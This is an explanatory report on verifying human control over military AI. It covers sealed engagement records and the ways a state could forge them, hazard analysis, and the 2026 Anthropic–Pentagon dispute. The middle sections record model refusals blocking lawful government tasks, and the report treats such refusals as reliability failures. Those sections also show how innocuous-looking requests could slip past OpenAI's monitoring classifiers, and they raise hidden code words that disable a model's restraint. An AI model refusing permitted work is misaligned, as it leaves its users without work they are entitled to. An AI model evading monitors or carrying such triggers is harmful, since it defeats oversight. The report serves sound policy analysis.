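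The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the states' statements suggest why. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye insists that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. A state that reads the text this way has promised very little that an inspector could check. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) more hopefully judged that the report understated the group's progress but was enough to start treaty negotiations.

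Those negotiations did not follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the November review conference weakened its mandate line by line. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final night, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

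States now have until 2028 to work out the instrument. The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press notes. One country could also block an agreement on verification. States that have not agreed to prohibit anything are unlikely to agree soon on who may look inside their drones. However, Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue one elsewhere.

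### Software that never fires

A treaty that covered only weapons would leave much of State A's pipeline unregulated, even if the treaty were strict and its inspectors excellent. The nomination and planning models cannot launch anything themselves, and the December draft would not treat them as autonomous weapons as long as an officer approves each strike. State A could use these models to prepare a surprise attack, then carry it out with piloted aircraft and artillery that contain no AI, and all its drones would still pass inspection.

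The boundary becomes less clear if State A sets its fire-control software to approve a strike when the officer does not respond. The models, the software and the drone then identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so together they could count as a single autonomous weapon. An inspector who opened the drone would still find a machine that acts only on external commands, because the violation would be a setting on a computer at headquarters.

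Planning software has also received less attention in the talks. The UN disarmament office's website lists the side events for the September session, and only one has military AI "beyond weapons" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

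## Can a whole command-and-control pipeline be verified?

The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression begins with the use of armed force by one state against another. By that definition, only a state can commit aggression, not a planning model or a drone. State A commits it when its leaders order an attack and its forces carry it out. Of the three units an inspector could examine, only the pipeline contains both the order and the attack. It also contains the officers and other software that could do the planning model's work if the model refused.

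Leaders already make promises about whole command-and-control pipelines. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary also affirmed the need for human control.

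The American text does not define human control or mention inspections, data exchanges or any other check. Under it, AI could still detect incoming missiles, predict where they will land and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, and both governments could still say that a human had decided.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" is weaker than "decides", and "major" probably leaves out most drone strikes. Eight days later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how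 the understanding would work. The two leaders had also agreed in September to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Each side could use the channel to ask questions, but the other could answer without providing evidence.

### A sealed record of every attack

The most detailed proposal for checking a promise of human control is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that nobody can prove a drone has no hidden autonomous mode, so they proposed that inspectors check whether a person controlled each attack that took place. In a later post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*,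 Gubrud (2014) argued that a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify, while a requirement for human control of each attack may be practical to verify.

One proposal would require every attack by a remotely operated weapon to have an operator who controls the weapon and a commander who authorises its use, though one person could fill both roles. An international organisation would register the weapons and check the records. Defences against incoming missiles could fire automatically under human supervision when people would be too slow to respond, but never at human targets.

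Suppose that State A's drone is circling a bridge when the nomination model puts forward a truck.

1. At 14:02:10 the truck appears on the approver's console. The console records everything the officer sees, and a camera films the screen and the officer's hands. The console works only with physical keys that carry the identity codes of the operator and the commander.
2. At 14:04:25 the officer selects the truck, and at 14:04:34 gives the command to fire.
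3. The console saves the part of the recording that leads up to and includes both commands. This is the primary record of the attack, and State A keeps it.
4. The console computes a hash of the record. A device called a "glass box" stores the hash together with the time of the command, 14:04:34. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". The box is "glass" because its hardware and software are public, so both sides can check what it does.
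5. At 14:04:36 the missile leaves the drone. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. The console sends its identifier to the drone, where the second box stores that too.

State A has now committed itself to one version of events without showing it to anyone. Inspectors later visit to check that the boxes work and download the identifiers. A thief who stole the database could learn from the time stamps how many attacks State A made and when. Only the hashes would be gibberish, although Gubrud and Altmann say this of the whole database.

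State A keeps the record itself secret until releasing it can no longer affect the fighting. An updated version of the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. The organisation then asks for some records at random and others because someone has raised doubts about an attack. State A hands over the record of the truck, and the organisation computes its hash again. If the hash matches the earlier one, the inspector can watch the officer select the truck and fire, see who was responsible, and confirm that the launch came two seconds after the command.

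State A may want to hide part of the record, such as the quality of its cameras, and Gubrud and Altmann would let it reveal only selected details. But a single hash can be checked only against the complete file, so the console would have to hash the video, commands and identities separately and then seal those hashes together.

### How could inspectors spot a false record?

State A could try to cheat at several points.

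| What State A does | What could give it away |
|---|---|
| Edits the record later | The new hash does not match the old one |
| Lets the drone fire alone, then has an officer press the button | The launch time is earlier than the command time |
| Lets the drone fire alone and makes no console record | The drone's glass box shows a launch without an identifier |
| Attacks with an unregistered drone | Wreckage, or an attack that matches no identifier |
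| Stages the video before sealing it | The drone's own data may contradict it |
| Has an officer approve everything unread | Very short review times |

Comparing the times works only if both clocks are accurate. In the attack on the truck, the command and the launch are two seconds apart. If the clocks could differ by three seconds, the recorded times would not show which came first.

A hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. State A builds both the console and the drone, so with enough effort it could make them produce false records that agree.

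Inspectors would therefore need evidence from outside the scheme. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for hundreds of drones that adapt to events together. If State B's own sensors show that the truck left a tunnel three seconds before the missile hit it, an officer is unlikely to have spent two minutes considering the strike. Altmann adds that a swarm may split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Wreckage can also help, because a drone with no means of receiving remote commands almost certainly acted autonomously.

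Kallenborn acknowledges that these clues can mislead. Hundreds of drones may be following routes that people programmed in advance, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Drones that explode on their targets cause another difficulty because they destroy the second glass box. Altmann would have such a drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would store both hashes. Inspectors would lose the independent record that makes forgery hard. Altmann says rules for these weapons, and ways to prevent cheating more generally, still need study. He also expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, which seems right for a large drone but less so for a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars.

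Even if the scheme worked perfectly, a record opened eight months later could not warn State B of a surprise attack. Gubrud thinks the risk of exposure should be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. That risk may deter a government that expects to need its reputation next year, but it is a weaker deterrent for one that expects to win within a week.

The records also cannot show whether a war is lawful. The scheme is close to useless for checking the Biden–Xi statement, because its first record would be of a nuclear strike. Each side would need evidence that is available before anyone fires.

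### Watching an exercise

Under the Vienna Document, a set of rules among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, governments already announce large military exercises in advance and invite foreign observers. Altmann proposes requiring states to accept such observation for remotely operated weapons, preferably by an international organisation.

In State A's case, observers could follow practice nominations through the pipeline, using a dummy missile. They could ask an approver not to respond for thirty seconds and see whether the fire-control software treats the lack of response as approval. They could also insert false nominations, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and count how many the approvers reject.

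An exercise would also show how fast the pipeline normally runs. If ten approvers each need six minutes per nomination, they can handle 100 nominations an hour. Suppose State A later strikes 1,000 new targets in one hour of a real war. It may have added 90 approvers or prepared the list beforehand, but it may also have shortened the review or removed it. State B would know something had changed and could ask for the records.

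State A would send its best officers to the test and tell them to take their time. Human approvers are at least as good as any language model at recognizing a test. State A can also return to its usual settings once the observers leave.

### Two keys

Under the two-person rule for American Minuteman missile crews, two officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A visitor can see this arrangement without learning anything about the missile's guidance or targets.

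State A could require two officers to approve every strike. If each overlooks 20% of wrongful nominations and they judge independently, both will overlook only 4%. But if the second officer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%. Sealed records would help distinguish the two cases, because two officers who agreed on all of the last 5,000 nominations were probably not judging independently.

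A two-person rule is good evidence that a single officer or program won't act without authority. It protects much less against an order from the government, which both officers will probably obey.

### What could go wrong with one approval?

Safety engineers can use Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control, to examine a pipeline before anything goes wrong. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who commands what and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each command could be dangerous, and finally they look for the causes.

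The table applies the method to one command in State A's pipeline, the approver's "approve", which goes to the fire-control software.

| How the command could be dangerous | Example | A safeguard that inspectors could test |
|---|---|---|
| The officer does not give it when it is needed | A rocket launcher fires on State A's troops while its nomination waits in a queue | Urgent nominations go to a second officer, never to automatic approval |
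| The officer gives it when it should not be given | The database still lists a school as a barracks | The console shows the age of each record and blocks old ones |
| The officer gives it too early or too late | The truck has left and a bus has taken its place | The console requires a fresh image before approval |
| It stays in force too long | The drone uses an hour-old approval on another vehicle | Each approval expires after five minutes |

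The promise that "humans decide" is too vague to test, but an inspector can easily check whether an approval expires after five minutes. The analysis could therefore turn a broad promise into a list of specific, testable ones. State A and State B could do the analysis together on an invented pipeline without revealing secrets.

Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe spent nearly two years on a set of recommended practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. They recommended testing the whole system as well as its components, identifying and correcting hazards before the system enters a new setting, and giving special attention to catastrophic errors in strategic command and control. The participants were academics and former officials who could not commit their governments.

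Khlaaf and Myers West want AI that supports military decisions to meet established limits on risk, such as those in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's safety standard. They reject average human performance as the test because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. State A could not satisfy them by showing that its nomination model makes fewer mistakes than a tired analyst.

Hazard analysis depends on which losses the analysts choose to include. State A's engineers will list civilian deaths and strikes on their own troops. They are unlikely to list an illegal war, because starting one would be a deliberate decision by their government.

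### How much does an approval prove?

Suppose one officer works for 12 hours and receives 300 nominations to approve. Without breaks, the officer has 2.4 minutes for each. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the officer can complete only 72, and State A would need five officers to review all 300. The sealed records would show 300 human approvals whether one officer rushed the reviews or five did them carefully.

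Whether 2.4 minutes is enough depends on what the officer has to do. Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. The duty applies to the actual target, so a commander cannot fully meet it at the moment of switching on an autonomous weapon. In State A's pipeline, software gathers the information and may assess much of its reliability before the officer sees anything. The officer might decide a building's legal status in two minutes, but only by trusting the software about what the building is.

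Gubrud and Altmann set a far stricter standard, under which a commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or even on data processed by software. State A's data-fusion software alone would violate this standard, and many modern armies would probably violate it too.

Real cases suggest that human approval is often a weaker check than the word implies. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. A sealed record of the Tornado attack would have shown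 an authorised crew deciding to fire, and it would have passed Gubrud and Altmann's checks on timing and identity.

The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming towards them, so the case is weaker evidence about planned air strikes, where officers usually have more time. The reporting on Lavender, the Israeli system, concerns targets that officers could in principle have studied for longer. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

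The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to compare their account with complete records. Sealed records could settle a dispute like this, because the time stamps would show whether reviews usually took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

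The 2026 Iran war provides newer evidence on a larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged more than one target every 90 seconds. This rate does not measure how long each review took, since many officers can work at once and may have approved targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, which makes it harder to ensure meaningful human control.

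One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. It also quotes retired American general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. AI's exact role remains unresolved, but if Petraeus is right, the strike was consistent with a promise that humans decide every use of force.

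Inspectors could ask how often approvers reject nominations, which would be better evidence than the approval itself. If about 10% of nominations are wrong, 300 nominations will contain around 30 errors, and an officer who rejects only two is missing most of them. The false nominations planted in exercises would give a more reliable figure, because the inspectors would know which nominations were false. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

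### Where does the pipeline end?

A command-and-control pipeline has no obvious boundary. State A's could include the analyst who last updated the map, the company that runs the data centre and the minister who approves the campaign. A treaty that covered all of them would cover most of the government, but naming only some would give State A a reason to move work to the others.

A practical answer is to start at the weapon and work backwards. For each weapon, State A would declare who gives the final permission to fire, what that person sees and who can overrule the decision. Any command that reached the weapon without going through that person would be a violation. Inspectors would not need a complete map of the pipeline. However, they would not be checking the planning model or the ministers, so this approach would suit the human-decision promise much better than a promise not to start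 a war.

State A can also rearrange its pipeline within minutes of an inspection. Engagement records avoid much of this problem because each attack must produce the same kind of record no matter how State A arranges the pipeline.

Some changes are slower because, as Kallenborn points out, an army has to fit autonomous weapons into its doctrine, organisation and training, and outsiders may notice. Gubrud and Altmann expected in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need testing on a scale that is hard to hide. That was reasonable for new kinds of aircraft, but State A needs no test programme to make its fire-control software treat silence as approval. The replies are therefore fairly strong for lasting changes but weak for a change made the night before an attack.

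Secrecy is the hardest objection. The pipeline shows what State A can see, how it chooses targets and how quickly it can respond, which State B would want to know before attacking. Altmann replies that the state keeps its own data, that the hashes do not reveal its contents, and that the delay makes the records less useful to an enemy. Armed forces already record their remote attacks routinely, so the main obstacle is political will. Altmann also suggests that states could start before a treaty exists, by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary who could later confirm that a recording is genuine.

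This would protect the records only until someone opened them. Even a year-old video shows how good State A's sensors are and what its officers accept as a target, and much of that would still be useful in the next war. Nuclear command is even more sensitive, and it has no routine attacks to sample. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation nearly nine months after the Minab strike.

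## What happened when AI companies tried to limit Pentagon use?

No state has yet let a rival check how it uses military AI, so the closest cases are domestic. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep their models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on training and a contract, while OpenAI also kept control of safety software that runs alongside its model.

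### How Anthropic restrained Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic limited Claude Gov.

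Anthropic trained its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Claude Gov also had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block a request or change an answer. The commercial version's equivalent safeguard can sometimes intervene.

The third limit was a usage policy. It allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The order calls it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy, read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

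Suppose an officer had asked Claude Gov to rank forty vehicles by military value, and other software had then fired at the first one on the list. The request would have looked like an ordinary sorting task. Even if the monitor had given the prompt a high score, nobody at Anthropic would have known.

Anthropic could still ask how Claude was being used, but asking carried risks. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to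 the use. The Pentagon still listed the executive's question among its reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk.

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing about the contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, partly because it thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

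On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

### What OpenAI did differently

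OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trained restraints into the model | OpenAI supplies no model without safety training |
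| Location | Anthropic cannot reach the model once it is in service | The model runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates |
| Monitoring | Anthropic cannot see the risk scores | OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers |
| Staff | Anthropic supplies the model and answers feedback and requests | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |
| Contract | Bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Allows all lawful purposes, with listed limits |

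A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as permitted and forbidden requests. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also criticised other companies for removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The California court's account of Claude Gov largely supports that criticism, although Anthropic had kept the model's training.

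In a staff memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "just straight up lies". Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business and was not a neutral judge, but outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims against the published terms.

### Could a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI's main technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon needs "edge deployment", where the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. Since the agreement allows only cloud deployment, OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons.

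That argument is good for a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but much weaker for one that stays in contact. Remote pilots already fly such drones, and a program in a data centre could send the same commands.

Delay would make the cloud model poor at steering a missile into a moving truck. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high-orbit communications satellite and back down, so sending a picture to the data centre and a command back takes about half a second. If the model needs a few more seconds to respond, the total might be five seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres. But the model could choose the truck as the target and leave the steering to a simple tracking program on the drone. Delay also matters less for buildings, because they do not move.

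In State A's pipeline, the planning model could run entirely in a data centre, with no large language model at the edge. If the fire-control software treated thirty seconds of silence as approval, the model's draft could still send a drone to attack without any human decision.

Cloud deployment still has some value. It rules out one way of building an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon cannot easily load the model onto thousands of drones, but it leaves other ways open. OpenAI may also be able to see requests that Anthropic could not.

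### What would the classifier see?

A classifier in OpenAI's cloud can examine what the Pentagon sends to the model and what the model returns. It can probably catch a request that openly asks the model to pick a person and order a strike. It would have more trouble with the request to rank the forty vehicles, which looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or another program will fire at the first vehicle listed. Whether the use crosses OpenAI's red line depends on software elsewhere in the pipeline.

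Patterns across requests could provide clues. If requests arrive every two seconds all night and call for answers containing only coordinates, a machine is probably reading the answers. But a harmless logistics program might produce much the same pattern, so someone would have to investigate.

Suppose the Pentagon sends 100,000 requests a day, and ten of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests would flag nine violations and about 1,000 permitted requests. To tell them apart, OpenAI's cleared staff would need to know which programs receive the answers and who reads them.

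That makes the cleared staff as important as the classifier. They could ask officers how a system works and, if the Pentagon let them, trace how the model's answers are used. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many staff there are or which military systems they may inspect. "Independently verify" therefore seems too strong. OpenAI can check whether the requests reaching its cloud resemble forbidden ones, but it depends on the Pentagon to learn what happens after the model answers.

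OpenAI also has limited options if it finds a violation. It says it could terminate the contract, though it does not expect to need to. Termination would not undo a strike that had already happened, and it would leave OpenAI in roughly the position Anthropic was in.

### When does policy require human control?

The contract language that OpenAI published puts two conditions on its autonomous weapons ban. The ban applies only if the Pentagon uses the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", and only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line in the announcement has neither condition.

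The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot. If senior officials approved a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, using an OpenAI model to direct it would cross the announced red line. It would also breach the contract only if "appropriate" judgment amounts to a requirement for human control. The Pentagon wrote the directive and would have a strong claim to interpret it.

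The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models would have to meet the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. The published text partly supports this, because its testing requirement cites the directive's 2023 date. But the wording on human control gives no date, so OpenAI's answer may rest on a generous reading or on terms it has not published.

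OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The added text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. The announced changes did not affect the clause on autonomous weapons.

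More documents became public in September. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and a contract reflecting OpenAI's work on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

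All four 2025 agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. These engineers may know far more about military use than an outside inspector would. But they would also be checking systems they had helped to build, and their employer wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

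### Restraint as a reliability risk

The Pentagon thought Anthropic's restrictions could cause failures in battle. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If that account is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

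Claude's refusals had already caused problems for the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

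If a planning model wrongly refused only one lawful request in 1,000, a headquarters that sent it 2,000 requests a day would still get about two wrongful refusals daily. Staff could easily work around a refusal to summarise a fuel report, but a refusal during an attack might get people killed.

State B would want the planning model to refuse even when State A badly needed its help, but State A's commanders would call that refusal a malfunction.

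The facts about Claude Gov weaken part of the Pentagon's case. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. By August the government had backed away from its claim about a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

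The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it, causing the model to refuse some requests. State B would similarly fear a secret code word that switches off a model's restraint and makes it obey. A finite set of test questions cannot rule out either possibility.

OpenAI's arrangement looks worse than Anthropic's by the Pentagon's own reasoning. OpenAI runs the safety software, can update its classifiers and keeps "full discretion" over both, so it seems to have more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms within hours of rejecting Anthropic's. This suggests that the Pentagon cared less about technical control than about who had the final say over permitted uses and whether it trusted the supplier.

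### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for public criticism. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited the email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

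On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Its case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier could meet this definition without a bad motive. Katsas also took the reliability argument seriously, warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

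Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

The remark about amber does not contradict the California court's finding that deployed models do not change. The Pentagon can keep a tested version for as long as it likes, but it will soon want a better one, and Anthropic decides how to train the new version. An inspector who certifies a model faces the same problem.

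Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests of each new version would be inadequate. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the judges were right to worry, foreign inspectors have even more reason to, since they would have much less access than the Pentagon, which can test a model on its own systems for weeks.

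Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the word appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, openly enforcing restrictions that the government dislikes would not qualify. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat, as Anthropic did.

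The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, but the two courts disagreed on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it work, and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and that talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public.

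On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In late November, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

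### The Pentagon replaced Claude

Neither lawsuit could make the Pentagon keep using Claude. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the injunction still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers lawfully. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that there were "many other vendors" who would never hold a veto over the department.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had directed Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months so that the Pentagon would not be without a model during the change. OpenAI had agreed on 27 February to deploy its models in classified environments. By September, Vincent reported, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

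Anthropic kept its two red lines, and the Pentagon replaced it with suppliers whose terms it preferred. This kind of substitution makes a refusal ineffective unless the refused help is scarce. The case does not show that the Pentagon then used another company's model for the purposes Anthropic had prohibited, and the public record leaves open whether it ever wanted to.

Government officials were willing to deal with Anthropic again over its newer Mythos model, which was harder to replace. In April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, White House officials were discussing working with the company on Mythos, which Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

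A company has more leverage when its model is hard to replace, but that can also lead the state to override the company's terms. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would have made sense only if Claude was too useful to lose.

### What could a rival state use?

State B would have none of the powers that Anthropic and OpenAI had. It doesn't train State A's models, so it cannot build in a restraint or withhold the next version. It has no contract to terminate and cannot sue State A in a court that both accept. Anthropic saw the Pentagon's internal papers on the designation, including Michael's memo, only after it sued. No inspector could rely on getting comparable evidence from a rival government.

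Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, even though Anthropic's facility had Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. State A would be far more reluctant to show its prompts to State B's officers than the Pentagon was to show its prompts to Anthropic. State A would also be unlikely to let State B run classifiers on those prompts, since State B could use the same software to spy on State A's plans or interrupt them.

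State B might ask the supplier to act as a witness. A supplier that runs the model could state publicly that it has seen no violations, which would be some evidence. But it would depend on State A for money and permission to operate, and State A's secrecy laws would limit what it could reveal. After the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's question about Venezuela, other suppliers may also hesitate to ask such questions.

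State B can learn from the wording of the OpenAI contract. If State A promises human control "where our policy requires it", State A can change the promise by changing the policy. A treaty would need its own definition of human control and a rule that neither side can change it alone. Two states can agree on those terms without inspecting anything, but they would still need a way to check compliance.

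State B does have one advantage over a supplier, because State A cannot get State B's restraint from anyone else, whereas the Pentagon could buy another company's model. If State A wants State B to limit its weapons in return, State A has a reason to keep its own promise and to accept some inspection that it would never accept from a contractor.

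## What could play the launcher's part for military AI?

Even if State A agrees to some inspection to get limits on State B's weapons, the two sides still need something to count. Launchers suited nuclear treaties for five reasons, and each can be used to test a substitute.

1. The forbidden act needs it. A stored warhead could not take part in a surprise attack without a launcher.
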